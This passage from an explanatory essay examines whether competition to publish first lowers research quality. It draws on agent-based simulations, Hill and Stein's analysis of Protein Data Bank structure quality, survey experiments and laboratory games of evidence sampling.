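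Another remedy is to give more credit to the runner-up. *eLife* and the PLOS journals offer "scoop protection", which means they will consider a paper even if another team has just published the same finding. In Tiokhin's simulation, a scooped scientist could test the data she had collected so far and earn partial credit if the result was significant. Larger samples then became more common, because the scientists most at risk of being scooped could still earn some credit.

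But scoop protection raised sample sizes only when studies had a start-up cost. Without one, even scientists without rivals evolved toward very small samples, because running as many tiny studies as possible was the quickest way to collect significant results. In the simplified calculation, full credit for finishing second would at best move a scientist up to the top row of the table, where the best sample with no start-up cost would be the smallest one allowed. A field where studies are quick and cheap would therefore need something besides scoop protection to increase sample sizes.

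Increasing the reward for negative results, another popular reform, made matters worse in the 2021 version of the model. Tiokhin explains why in his essay on the paper, *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* Scientists in the model get the same reward for a negative result however weak the study. Small studies often miss real effects, so they became an easy way to produce negative papers. He concludes that the reform would backfire unless journals also checked the studies' quality.

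### When competition discourages cheating

Competition can also have the opposite effect. *Competition for publication-based rewards* (Felgenhauer, 2024) models a researcher who needs a publication to get a job. She can run experiments in private, one after another, and show the editor only a favorable result. Or she can fake one, which guarantees publication but has a downside for her. Felgenhauer then adds a second researcher, who works on a different claim. Both can publish, but there is only one job, and if both publish, each has an even chance of getting it.

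The rival makes a publication worth less, which reduces the expected payoff from faking more than the payoff from honest experimentation. A researcher who fakes a result always publishes, so she bears the whole loss, while one who experiments honestly may never get a publishable result and so has less to lose. Competition can therefore lead a researcher to switch from faking to experimenting, but not from experimenting to faking. It also makes her give up sooner on a claim that keeps failing, so fewer false claims pass by luck after many attempts.

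In one of Felgenhauer's examples, faking results is not worthwhile, each experiment gives the right answer three times in four, and half of all claims are true. His formulas imply that a researcher with no rival would keep experimenting until something publishable appeared, so the editor would eventually publish every claim and be right half the time. With a rival, there is an equilibrium in which each researcher stops after six failures, and the editor is right 59 percent of the time. That is still below the 75 percent the editor would achieve if each researcher ran a single experiment and reported it.

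Felgenhauer's argument doesn't contradict Tiokhin's, because the two describe different kinds of competition. Felgenhauer's researchers compete for a job, and it doesn't matter who publishes first, a kind of race he leaves to future work. Tiokhin's scientists compete for the same finding, and every extra observation increases the risk that a rival will publish it first. More competition for jobs could discourage fraud even as more competition for a finding encourages haste, and a young biologist may face both.

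The models also differ in what a scientist can do instead of competing. Felgenhauer's researcher weighs the reward against the downsides of her methods, so a smaller reward makes tricks with large downsides less attractive. In the evolutionary models, only relative success matters. If every paper were worth half as much, the same laboratories would still be the most successful and their methods would still spread. Which description fits better depends on whether people who fail to publish have other options. Felgenhauer notes that if competition became tougher because jobs outside universities had also disappeared, the academic job would be worth more and serious misconduct would become more tempting.

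### How far to trust the simulations

One referee of the 2021 paper complained that "None of the results surprise, given how the ABM [agent-based model] was constructed." This is partly fair. If larger samples take longer and only the first result counts, competition will obviously push sample sizes down. But the effect of rewarding negative results and the benefit of start-up costs were not obvious. A simulation can show that an argument is consistent and what else follows from it, but not that its assumptions are true of any actual field, or how large the effect would be there.

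A simulation can also contain mistakes. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the 2016 simulation from its written description and found an error in the original program. It had ignored changes in how often each laboratory chose to replicate earlier work. With the error corrected, replication at first spread until it made up nearly all research, because journals in the simulation accepted every replication. But laboratories did these replications carelessly too, and once effort had fallen far enough, careless new studies brought laboratories greater rewards. The main conclusion still held, but the error had gone unnoticed for more than six years in a widely cited paper. No referee checked the code of the 2021 model either, but Tiokhin and his colleagues hired someone outside the team to check it.

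The evidence from real laboratories fits the evolutionary account only loosely. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and that chance did not improve over the five decades, despite repeated appeals from statisticians. We would expect this if career incentives were stronger than good advice. But power didn't fall either, whereas simulated laboratories keep getting worse until they reach a limit. Real fields may already be near the limit, or something may be preventing further decline, such as referees who reject very small studies or scientists who care about being right. Smaldino and McElreath accept that the quality of a scientist's work also affects her career, and that in some fields this may be enough to offset the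 pressure to publish.

These models also don't establish how faithfully students copy their supervisors' methods, which the mechanism depends on. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex used student volunteers to test a different link, whether people gather less evidence when they have a competitor.

If scientists mostly copy their methods from other scientists, a laboratory's standards should change slowly and be much the same on every project. But if they choose to hurry because they fear a particular rival, the same laboratory should be less careful on projects where a rival is likely than on those where it has no competition.

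## Are contested protein structures worse than uncontested ones?

The Protein Data Bank scores each protein structure for how well the researchers carried out the work, so it is possible to check whether the same laboratory takes less care when a rival is likely. The scores are easier to understand if you know how crystallographers build a model of a protein.

### From crystal to model

A crystallographer first tries to grow orderly crystals from a concentrated solution of the protein. Nobody can reliably predict which conditions will work, so she tries one mixture after another, changing the temperature or the acidity. This is often the slowest part of the project. She takes her best crystals to a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. The crystal scatters the rays into a pattern of spots, from which she calculates a map of where the protein's electrons are densest.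 She fits atoms into the map, calculates the spots this model would produce, and adjusts the model to better match the spots she recorded. This last step, called refinement, takes an experienced crystallographer from hours to weeks, and she decides when the model is good enough. *Validation of protein crystal structures* (Kleywegt, 2006) describes building and refining a model as subjective, and argues that crystallographers need quality control for that reason.

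A scientist who fears a rival can save time by settling for mediocre crystals or ending the refinement early. Mediocre crystals give worse resolution. Resolution is the smallest spacing between layers of the crystal that she can detect from the diffraction spots. It is measured in angstroms (ten-billionths of a meter), and smaller numbers are better. Crystallographers can make out individual atoms below 1.5 angstroms, but only larger features of the folded chain above 4 angstroms.

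Ending the refinement early mainly worsens a score called R-free. Before refining her model, the crystallographer sets aside about a tenth of her data. R-free measures how badly the finished model predicts that tenth, so she cannot improve the score by fitting the model to noise in the rest. A perfect model would score zero and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63. For structures with a resolution of 2 angstroms or better, a rule of thumb sets the highest acceptable R-free at a tenth of the resolution plus 0.05, which gives 0.25 at 2 angstroms.

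Ramachandran outliers are places where a model's backbone bends at an angle rarely seen in real proteins. A few are genuine, but most are mistakes. *On the evolution of the quality of macromolecular models in the PDB* (Brzezinski, Dauter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average X-ray structure in the Protein Data Bank had a resolution of 2.13 angstroms, an R-free of 0.23 and 0.5 percent outliers.

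Hill and Stein put the three measures on a common scale and added them into a single quality index. The archive calculates or checks each measure with its own software, so researchers cannot misreport them. But resolution also depends on the protein. Large, floppy proteins tend to form poor crystals however patient the scientist is, so a resolution of 3 angstroms may reflect haste or may be the best anyone could have done. The results of comparing structures' quality therefore depend partly on how researchers account for differences between proteins.

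### Poor structures in prestigious journals

Crystallographers found a larger proportion of poor structures in general-science journals before economists looked for such a pattern. Brown and Ramaswamy (2007), in *Quality of protein crystal structures*, compared models in the archive, adjusting for resolution, protein size, the novelty of the protein's sequence and the date of deposit. *Nature*, *Molecular Cell*, *Science* and *Cell* came last in their ranking, and the specialist *FEBS Journal* came first.

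Brown and Ramaswamy suggested several reasons for this. Competition may be fiercer for the structures that end up in top journals, or reviewers at general journals may know less about crystallography and miss more defects. Hill and Stein doubt that weak reviewing is the whole explanation, because they found that the structures of more important proteins were worse by a similar amount even within the same journal.

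Read and Kleywegt (2009), in *Case-controlled structure validation*, paired each structure with another of similar resolution, size and year of deposit, and found little evidence that quality varied with the prestige of the journal. They suspected that Brown and Ramaswamy had wrongly assumed a linear relationship between quality and resolution, when the relationship is strongly curved. The structures in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* have an average resolution of about 2.5 angstroms, which is worse than usual, so a line fitted mostly to typical structures could make them look worse than they are.

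The objection is fair, but pairing structures by resolution can hide haste. A team might rush to the synchrotron with poor crystals, get a resolution of 3 angstroms when better crystals would have given 2.5, and then build the best model its data allow. Read and Kleywegt would compare this structure with others at 3 angstroms and find nothing wrong with it. They acknowledge that a biologist choosing between two models wants the more accurate one and doesn't care how carefully somebody handled inferior data. Their method tests how well teams built their models, given the crystals they had.

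Brzezinski and colleagues examined 141,154 structures deposited up to December 2019. They ranked each one against earlier structures of about the same resolution, so they didn't have to assume a linear relationship between quality and resolution. The average structure in the archive was better than 59 percent of its predecessors. Among 91 journals, *Nature Structural & Molecular Biology*, *Cell* and the *EMBO Journal* had the lowest averages, all just under 50 percent. This supports Brown and Ramaswamy, although the ranking didn't account for the size of the structures, which Read and Kleywegt had matched. Around 1999, journals with more impact tended to publish worse structures, but by 2018 there was no correlation. Quality had risen in nearly all of the most popular journals over the previous decade, most of all in *Science* and *Nature*.

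Journal prestige is a poor measure of competition to solve a structure. An editor at *Nature* chooses papers after seeing the results, and may accept a rough structure because it settles an exciting question. To find out whether proteins likely to attract competition end up with rougher structures, researchers need to know how attractive each protein was before anyone solved its structure.

### Predicting which proteins will matter

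Hill and Stein started with 128,876 X-ray structures deposited between 1971 and 2018. They kept only projects that produced a single structure, and only the first structure of each protein, since a team that improves on a published structure is not racing to be first. They also excluded membrane proteins, which are exceptionally hard to crystallize. Of the remaining 20,434 structures, 16,215 came from ordinary university and company laboratories. The rest came from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that solve structures to fill gaps in coverage and rarely publish papers on them. The estimates that follow cover only the university and company structures.

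Hill and Stein measured each protein's potential by predicting how highly its paper would rank in citations over the first three years. They used only facts available beforehand: the type of protein, the organism and gene it came from, and how many papers scientists had written about it before anyone knew its shape. This gave them more than 4,000 possible predictors, and some were bound to match the citation record by chance, so they used LASSO, a statistical procedure that discards predictors that contribute little. Human proteins and proteins already studied heavily tended to have higher potential.

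The predictions explain about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank. Much of the rest presumably comes from luck, the fame of the team and the quality of its work, which are not meant to count toward potential. Scientists surely also know things about a protein's prospects that are not in any database. If so, the measure only approximates the potential they saw when they chose their projects, and this kind of error usually makes a real relationship look weaker.

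### Important proteins, rougher structures

Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. The high-potential structures were likely to reach about the 63rd percentile for citations, and the low-potential ones about the 31st. The table shows the differences between the high- and low-potential structures, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates. The third column adjusts for protein size, and the last compares projects run by the same senior scientist.

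| High potential compared with low | All ordinary laboratories | Adjusted for size | Same senior scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a detected race | +3.8 points | +3.8 points | not estimated |
| Years from X-ray data to deposit | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| Quality, in standard deviations | −0.67 | −0.61 | −0.49 |

All three predictions of their model hold in the first column. Races were over 60 percent more common for high-potential proteins, although only about one in ten of even the most promising were in a detected race. Teams finished high-potential structures about two and a half months, or 11 percent, sooner. The quality gap is large, at about 0.7 standard deviations, which is roughly a third of an angstrom in resolution and between 0.02 and 0.03 in R-free.

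Nearly three-quarters of the quality gap remains when Hill and Stein compare projects under the same senior scientist. Most of the gap therefore reflects something about the project rather than habits the laboratory inherited. The rest may exist because laboratories drawn to important proteins have somewhat lower standards in general, in which case the evolutionary account could explain part of the gap.

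The figures for time are weaker. Within laboratories, the time saved falls to about six weeks, and Hill and Stein cannot rule out that it is zero. They also had to measure from the day the team collected its X-ray data, because the archive doesn't record when anyone began growing crystals. The resolution is largely settled by that day, so refining a model for two months less may lead to a worse R-free and more outliers, but it cannot explain the worse resolution. If haste caused that too, it must have done so while the team was growing its crystals. Hill and Stein accept that their measure covers only part of the work, and they interpret it more cautiously than their other results.

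Some of the extra speed could have come from slightly larger teams rather than skipped work. The most promising projects had about 4.75 scientists credited with the structure and 7.5 authors on the paper, compared with 4.5 and 6.5 for the least promising. But the larger teams make the lower quality harder to explain, since a larger team with the same standards should have done at least as well.

### What about the structures that were actually contested?

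The headline result compares important proteins with unimportant ones. Hill and Stein also compared contested structures with uncontested ones, and got a very different result. After adjusting for size, they found that teams in detected races had taken 0.43 years (about five months) less than other teams, but that the quality of their structures was only 0.018 standard deviations lower, with a standard error of 0.028. This difference is indistinguishable from zero, and a difference of more than about 0.07 standard deviations is unlikely.

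Hill and Stein attribute the small figure to the way they detect races. The archive shows only whether a rival finished at nearly the same time, not how likely a rival seemed beforehand. Many scientists who feared a rival never had one, or had one who gave up, so their structures count as uncontested however much they rushed. Other scientists were in a race without suspecting it and took their time.

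A rough calculation suggests that this defense is reasonable for quality. Because races are rare and depend heavily on chance, proteins that ended up in one were only slightly more promising than the rest. If potential follows a bell curve, the average difference should be about 2.6 points of predicted citation rank, compared with 32 points between the high- and low-potential structures in the table. If quality falls with potential at the rate in the table, contested structures should be only about 0.05 standard deviations worse. Hill and Stein's estimate is compatible with both that difference and none at all, so the direct comparison is too imprecise to detect an effect of the size they claim.

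The same reasoning doesn't explain the difference in speed. Under the same assumptions, contested structures should have been finished about six days sooner, but they were finished five months sooner. Many teams may have known they had a rival, perhaps from conferences or mutual colleagues, and hurried because of it. If so, they hurried with no visible loss of quality, which would be a problem for the theory. But the measured period includes writing the paper, so the teams may have saved those months there without harming the structure.

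The method for detecting races may also favor fast teams. If a team worked slowly until its rival's structure was public, neither team would have counted as racing. The five months would then partly reflect which teams get counted, and be weaker evidence of how people behave under threat. Both explanations could be partly right, and the published estimates don't separate them.

So the claim that racing lowers quality rests on the comparison between high-potential and low-potential proteins. That comparison has a weakness too, because important proteins may be harder to solve in ways that size doesn't capture. Hill and Stein tried to rule this out with structural genomics groups, an instrumental-variables analysis and a survey experiment.

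### Does the gap matter to anyone who uses the structures?

Even if a difference of a third of an angstrom is statistically solid, whether it matters to a biologist depends on how she wants to use the structure. A crude model may be enough to understand roughly how a protein works, but a chemist designing a drug to fit into a pocket on the protein's surface needs to know where the atoms are. Hill and Stein take their thresholds for drug design from a 2003 review by Anderson, who recommended a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss the resolution threshold, and about 45 percent miss the R-free threshold.

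Most of those structures would presumably have missed the thresholds without any racing. But the thresholds fall near the middle of the range, where a modest change in quality moves many structures across them. If resolution followed a bell curve and the gap between high- and low-potential proteins were about as large as it is on the overall index, about a quarter of the low-potential structures would miss the 2.5-angstrom mark, compared with nearly half of the high-potential ones. The high-potential proteins are also the ones drug designers are most likely to want.

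Hill and Stein checked the thresholds against DrugBank, a database that links more than 11,000 approved and experimental drugs to the proteins they act on. More drugs targeted the proteins with better structures, and the numbers fell off close to both of Anderson's thresholds. This supports the thresholds, but it doesn't prove that poor structures hold back drug development. Hill and Stein used the best structure in the archive for each protein, and a company already interested in a protein has good reason to solve its structure again and do it better. Interest from drug designers could therefore lead to good structures, just as good structures could lead to drugs. The drop-offs near the thresholds are harder to explain this way, unless companies stop improving a structure once it is good enough for their purposes.

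### Changes since the data end

Hill and Stein downloaded the archive's main records in May 2018, and their headline figure is an average over the whole period they studied. By then, according to Brzezinski and colleagues, the link between a journal's impact and poor structures had disappeared, so the gap between important and unimportant proteins may also have narrowed. But that comparison was between structures of similar resolution, and structures of important proteins could still have worse resolution even if crystallographers now build equally good models from their data. Brzezinski and colleagues also remark that it is getting harder to publish a paper based on a crystal structure alone, even a good one. If so, being first to a structure matters less than it used to, and scientists may now compete to show how the protein works, which the archive's scores don't measure.

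Two technical changes have also altered how researchers determine protein structures. In cryo-electron microscopy, they image frozen molecules directly, without growing crystals. This method produced under 5 percent of the structures in Hill and Stein's data deposited since 2015. In 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, often accurately enough to give crystallographers a starting model.

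In Hill and Stein's model, these changes have opposing effects on quality. Skipping the crystals removes the step most dependent on luck, so more teams should succeed in starting a project, and each has more reason to fear a rival. A shared starting model may also bring competing teams closer together in time, which shortens the work further. But a good starting model also makes careful work quicker. Read and Kleywegt pointed out in 2009 that a structure built from an earlier, more accurate model inherits some of that model's quality. A team that begins with a good prediction may therefore lose less by stopping early, at least where the prediction is right, but a team in a hurry may be less likely to notice where it is wrong.

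## How do we know that racing is the cause?

In ordinary laboratories, structures of the most promising proteins score about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality than structures of the least promising. Fear of rivals would produce such a gap, but so could other causes. The structures of promising proteins may be harder to solve. Scientists with low standards may prefer to work on these proteins, or journals may accept lower-quality work in order to publish them.

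Another possible explanation is that scientists persist longer with important proteins. Suppose a famous protein and an obscure one both yield only poor crystals. The laboratory studying the obscure protein may give up, because few journals would want a rough structure of it, while the laboratory studying the famous one keeps trying and publishes what it can get. The archive would then hold more rough structures of famous proteins than of obscure ones, even if both kinds were equally hard to solve and nobody hurried.

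### Are important proteins harder?

Hill and Stein doubt that a protein's difficulty is closely related to its importance, because scientists can hardly predict how difficult a protein will be. Two proteins may differ by a single amino acid, yet one forms orderly crystals and the other never crystallizes. Size is the main exception, since large proteins are usually harder to crystallize and to model.

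Hill and Stein therefore adjusted for each structure's weight and the number of amino acids and atoms it contains. With these measures, they could explain 21 percent of the variation in quality, up from 7 percent, but the gap shrank by only about 10 percent. When they sorted the structures into size classes instead of fitting curves, the gap shrank by 1 percent.

Some of the remaining 79 percent of the variation must come from kinds of difficulty that nobody recorded. If all of it did, and if these hidden difficulties were as closely related to potential as size is, in proportion to their effect on quality, the gap between high- and low-potential proteins would fall from 0.6 to about 0.3 standard deviations, by an approximation that economists often use. This assumption is harsh because luck must account for some of the variation, so the true correction should be smaller. Hidden difficulty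 would have to be more closely related to potential than size is to explain the whole gap.

It might do so if laboratories persist with important proteins that prove difficult to crystallize. Hill and Stein's point about unpredictability doesn't rule this out, because a laboratory that cannot tell in advance whether a protein will crystallize still finds out after it has started, and must then decide whether the protein is important enough to continue.

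### Hasty scientists and lenient journals

Hill and Stein found a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations among projects run by the same senior scientist, so lasting differences in scientists' standards cannot explain it. Persistence could still explain it, because the same scientist may abandon a difficult protein that few people care about and keep working on one that would establish her reputation.

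The gap was also about 0.5 standard deviations within the same journal, so rough structures of important proteins can't come only from lenient journals. But this is weak evidence for racing, because editors choose papers partly for the importance of the protein and partly for the quality of the structure. If an obscure protein can get into *Nature* only with a superb structure, the structures of important proteins in *Nature* will look worse by comparison, even if nobody rushed.

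### Scientists with less reason to race

Hill and Stein's best evidence in the archive comes from structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams that solve protein structures to fill gaps in coverage. The National Institutes of Health funded the American groups through the Protein Structure Initiative, a 15-year program. Groups worldwide deposited nearly 15,000 structures, 4,219 of which are in Hill and Stein's sample. Only 19 percent of those led to a publication, compared with 83 percent for ordinary laboratories. One group, the Structural Genomics Consortium in Canada and the United Kingdom, describes itself as "less influenced by personal, institutional or commercial gain."

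If high-potential proteins are simply harder to work on, quality should fall as potential rises in both kinds of laboratory. If racing lowers quality, quality should fall faster in the ordinary laboratories. The table compares high-potential with low-potential proteins in each group, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates before they adjusted for size.

| High potential compared with low | Structural genomics groups | Ordinary laboratories | Difference |
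|---|---|---|---|
| Years from X-ray data to deposit | +0.15 | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Quality, in standard deviations | −0.26 | −0.65 | −0.39 |

Ordinary laboratories lost about 0.4 standard deviations more quality than the structural genomics groups, and adjusting for size barely changes this. On the least promising proteins, both did almost equally good work. On the most promising, the ordinary laboratories were about half a standard deviation behind. The ordinary laboratories also spent less time on important proteins than on unimportant ones, while the structural genomics groups spent more.

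The averages fit the theory less well. Structural genomics groups took 0.6 years from collecting X-ray data to depositing a structure, compared with 1.7 years for ordinary laboratories, and their structures were slightly better on all three measures of quality. If good work takes time, these groups should have been slower, because they had less reason to hurry.

Much of the difference in speed probably comes from writing papers. Ordinary laboratories usually deposit a structure when a manuscript is ready to submit. Structural genomics groups wanted their data out quickly and often wrote no paper. They also worked on smaller proteins and credited an average of 8.1 people with each structure, compared with 4.6 at ordinary laboratories. A large team that doesn't have to write a paper can be both fast and careful. Hill and Stein therefore compare how each group's work varied with the protein's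 importance, rather than which group was faster overall.

That choice is sensible, but if writing takes up so much of the measured time, ordinary laboratories may have finished important proteins sooner just by writing faster.

Quality also fell with potential among the structural genomics groups, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hill and Stein offer two explanations. These groups published about a fifth of their structures, so they may have raced a little, in which case competition could explain the full loss of 0.65 standard deviations in ordinary laboratories. Or important proteins may be harder in ways that size doesn't capture, in which case competition explains only the 0.39 difference between the two kinds of laboratory. The groups took longer over important proteins, which suggests that difficulty played some part. Hill and Stein prefer the smaller figure and call it a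 conservative lower bound.

The 0.4 is a lower bound only if difficulty affects both kinds of laboratory equally. A group that aims to cover as many kinds of protein as possible can drop a difficult one and move to the next. A university laboratory that has studied one protein for years, and needs a paper about it, has more reason to accept a rough structure. The link between a protein's importance and its difficulty could then be stronger in university laboratories, and part of the 0.4 would reflect their persistence with difficult proteins rather than racing.

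The figures on time are some evidence against difficulty as the explanation. Poor data take longer to turn into a model, so a laboratory struggling with a hard protein should need more time after collecting its data, but ordinary laboratories took less time on important proteins. However, the archive doesn't record the months spent growing crystals, when most of the difficulty would have arisen. The comparison with structural genomics suggests that difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though it may explain some of it.

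### Human proteins as a natural experiment

Hill and Stein also used an instrumental variable, which in this case is a factor that makes a race more likely but has no other effect on the quality of a structure. Many species have similar versions of the same protein, and scientists may want the human version more because it could be useful in medicine. Hill and Stein tested the five most common species in their data, and only human origin strongly predicted a race. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely than others to be in a detected race.

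After adjustment for size, structures of human proteins scored about 0.23 standard deviations lower than other structures. If the extra races caused all of that difference, then a 3.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of a race lowered scores by 0.23 standard deviations. At that rate, going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower them by about 7 standard deviations (0.23 divided by 0.033).

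The estimates imply that if a race were certain, a laboratory's work would be 7 standard deviations worse and a project would be more than five years shorter. No rival has that large an effect on quality, and the average project took only 1.75 years from data to deposit. Hill and Stein say that comparing no chance of a race with a certain one is extreme, and that nothing in their data comes near it. They scale the estimates to the 3.3-percentage-point difference they observed in the probability of a race, which gives a quality loss of about 0.2 standard deviations and a saving of two months.

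Scaling back makes the numbers plausible, but it also turns them back into the plain difference between human and other proteins. That difference measures the effect of competition only if nothing else makes the structures of human proteins worse, and there are other obvious possible causes. Laboratories often use bacteria to make the proteins they study, and many human proteins don't fold properly there, whereas bacterial ones usually do. Human proteins also tend to contain more floppy stretches.

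Hill and Stein checked for one such difference, size, and found that human structures were 6 or 7 percent smaller than the others. This is limited reassurance, because a small structure may come from a difficult protein. Crystallographers often cut the floppy parts off such a protein before they try to crystallize it.

A stricter test would compare human proteins with mouse proteins, which are chemically very similar but were no more likely than other proteins to be in a detected race. If the human structures were still clearly worse, protein chemistry would be an unlikely explanation.

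Hill and Stein also tried potential itself as the instrument, which gave a quality loss of nearly 16 standard deviations when a race is certain. If both factors affected quality only through competition, and that effect were linear, the two instruments should give about the same answer. The difference between 7 and 16 is too large to be due to chance. Hill and Stein suggest that the relationship between competition and quality may be curved. Potential may also lower quality in a way unrelated to rivals, such as through persistence.

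The two instruments are not independent either, because human origin is one of the inputs to the potential score, where it adds 7 points of predicted citation rank. The human instrument therefore largely repeats the comparison of important with unimportant proteins, and adds less confirmation than an independent instrument would.

### What scientists say they would do

In May 2023, Hill and Stein emailed 99,282 scientists in structural biology and nine other groups of fields and asked them about hypothetical projects. They randomly varied whether the wording mentioned a rival, so the scientists who read about one were similar on average to those who didn't, and had similar work in mind. Differences between laboratories or in how hard the proteins were to study therefore cannot explain any difference between the two groups' answers.

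The first question described a project with promising early results. Some respondents read that it would probably appear in a journal such as *Science* or *Nature*, and others that it would appear in a middling journal in their field. Among 309 structural biologists who had published structures in the archive, those who read about the top journal put the chance that another team was working on something very similar at 72 percent, compared with 57 percent for those who read about the middling one. Scientists expect more rivals on important projects, as the model predicts.

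These answers also help explain the improbable result of 7 standard deviations. Detected races were only about 4 percentage points more common for high-potential proteins than for low-potential ones, but the scientists' expectations differed by 15 points. If fear of a rival rises about four times as fast as the number of detected races, the estimated drop in quality when a scientist is certain of a rival shrinks from 7 standard deviations to a little under 2, and the time saved shrinks from five years to about 16 months. These figures are still suspiciously large, though no longer impossible, and the comparison is loose because the two tiers of journal may not match the two levels of potential.

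In the next question, Hill and Stein asked some respondents to suppose they were fairly confident that nobody else was working on a very similar project, with less than a 10 percent chance of a rival. They asked the others to suppose that the chance was above 90 percent. The structural biologists with no likely rival planned to spend 17 months finishing the project and submitting the paper, compared with 11 months for those with a likely rival.

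Respondents also said whether they would carry out six kinds of check before submitting:

- repeating the key experiments
- running additional supporting experiments
- reviewing the computer code
- reviewing the analysis
- proofreading the manuscript
- reviewing the literature thoroughly

Hill and Stein gave one point for yes and half a point for maybe, then averaged the six answers. A likely rival lowered the score by only 3.4 percent. Of the six answers, only those about additional experiments and proofreading fell by a statistically significant amount, and with six comparisons, the proofreading result could easily be chance. Scientists hardly changed their answers about reviewing code or analysis.

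Faced with a rival, respondents planned to spend a third less time but to skip almost none of the checks. One reason may be that the question recorded whether people would do a check, not how well they would do it. A scientist who would repeat an experiment three times without a rival, but only once with one, would answer yes in both cases. Respondents may also have planned to save the time by working longer hours or putting other projects aside, in which case quality need not suffer much. Or they may have been reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip a check. The survey is therefore much better evidence that having a rival makes scientists hurry than that it makes them careless.

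The question about time also compared two widely separated chances of having a rival, less than 10 percent and more than 90 percent. Moving from a middling journal to a leading one raised the expected chance by 15 points. If the response is proportional, the extra fear on an important project would shorten it by about a month. Senior scientists finished their own high-potential structures six weeks sooner, which is close to that estimate, although the six-week figure was statistically uncertain and covers a different stretch of the work.

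### Who answered, and in which fields

About 9 percent of the scientists contacted completed the survey, so people who worry about being scooped may be overrepresented, as in Hill and Stein's earlier survey. The comparison between respondents is still fair because the wording was assigned at random, but worried scientists may react more strongly to a rival than others would. Respondents were also describing what they would do, without a real competitor, an impatient student or a grant about to end. The survey can isolate the effect of a rival on scientists' plans, but only the archive records what they did, and it doesn't show why.

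In Hill and Stein's survey, 8,237 respondents answered all three questions. Besides structural biology, the survey covered fields in which scientists run experiments, including ecology, immunology, inorganic chemistry, optics and social psychology. In every field, respondents who imagined a likely rival planned to finish sooner. They also planned fewer checks in ten of the eleven groups, and the drop was statistically significant in nine. Two of the groups are overlapping samples of structural biologists, so the eleven results are not fully independent.

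A project's importance raised the expected chance of a rival much more in structural biology than in other fields. Hill and Stein conclude that the quality gap between important and unimportant work is probably smaller in those other fields, even if scientists who fear a rival react in much the same way.

They also suggest that the gap appears only in fields that meet three conditions. Scientists must agree in advance on which projects matter, as they can when the unsolved problems are well known. A biologist hoping to open a new subject may have nobody to race, because nobody else has thought of it. Scientists must also lose something by coming second. Finally, quality must come from steady work, because a field that depends on sudden breakthroughs may lose little when people stop early.

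The survey covered only experimental work, so it provides little evidence about mathematics or theoretical physics. Outside structural biology, the most direct evidence on whether racing changes what people do, rather than what they plan to do, comes from games, because researchers can give some players a rival and others none.

### Guessing the color of a grid

Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex built one such game in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (2019). They wrote that there was then little empirical evidence that competition to publish makes people do worse research. Scientists in focus groups had said that it led to careless work, but in laboratory experiments, competition had made people try harder. A rival might therefore lead a researcher to collect less evidence, or to collect the same evidence faster.

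The players were 260 students at Arizona State University. Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue. She could uncover one tile per second and guess at any time which color was in the majority. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents. The majority color covered 13, 15 or 17 of the tiles, so some grids were much harder than others. Tiokhin and Derex calculated that a player who has uncovered six yellow tiles and one blue can be about 88 percent sure that yellow is in the majority.

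Students without a rival played for 20 minutes and earned money for every correct guess. The others played against the recorded guesses of an earlier student of the same sex who had played alone. If the earlier student had guessed a grid correctly and in less time, the new player got nothing for that grid, whatever their guess. If the earlier student had guessed wrongly, the new player could still win or lose the usual amount.

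The rule strongly favors guessing first. Suppose the rival is right 80 percent of the time and a patient player is right 90 percent of the time. If she guessed before the rival with that accuracy, she would expect to earn 0.8 of a point per grid. If she guessed after him, she could score only on the fifth of grids he gets wrong, so she would expect 0.16. She would do better to guess before him even if her accuracy fell to 75 percent, because she would still expect 0.5.

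Students with a rival uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than students without one (statistical uncertainty about 2.4 to 5.0) and were 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly (about 3 to 11). Tiokhin and Derex had registered their predictions and analysis with the journal before collecting the data, so they could not have picked these results from a longer list.

To test effort, Tiokhin and Derex had half of the students solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile. A student with a rival could then get ahead by calculating faster, without uncovering fewer tiles. Students with a rival still uncovered 3.1 fewer tiles than those without one, and their accuracy was 7 points lower. They solved each problem 0.02 seconds faster on average, with an uncertainty range from 0.40 seconds faster to 0.35 seconds slower. Tiokhin and Derex called this difference in speed inconclusive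 by the standard they had set in advance, although a later exploratory analysis favored no effect.

Tiokhin and Derex suggest that the students guessed early because it was the easier way to win. In most earlier experiments, people could beat a competitor only by working harder, so they did. Scientists in a real laboratory can usually either work harder or cut corners. If people prefer the less tiring option, competition may encourage effort mainly where cutting corners is difficult. But Tiokhin and Derex warn that the arithmetic in their experiment may have been too easy for anyone to speed up much.

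Another detail of the design may have exaggerated the haste. Students without a rival had to play for the full 20 minutes. Those with a rival played until they had completed the same grids as the earlier student, so a bored student could finish earlier by guessing sooner. Some of the tiles may be missing because students wanted to leave, not because they feared being beaten.

The rivals in this game also didn't rush, because they had played alone. Tiokhin and Derex point out that in a real race both sides can react to each other. Under their rules, rushing on both sides would partly correct itself, because a rival who uncovers only a few tiles is often wrong, and the best response is then to slow down. But a wrong guess never wins in the game, whereas a scientist who publishes a wrong result first may get the credit for years before anyone finds the error, so her rival has less reason to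 wait.

### Choosing before someone else does

Frey (2020), in *Decisions from experience*, found a larger drop in the evidence people gathered, using a game less like publishing. He recruited 277 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each of eight rounds, players chose between two options that paid out varying amounts. Before choosing, they could draw sample payouts from either option to learn which was better on average. Some people played alone and could draw as many samples as they liked. Others sampled at the same time as an anonymous partner, and whoever stopped first chose an option and left the other for their partner.

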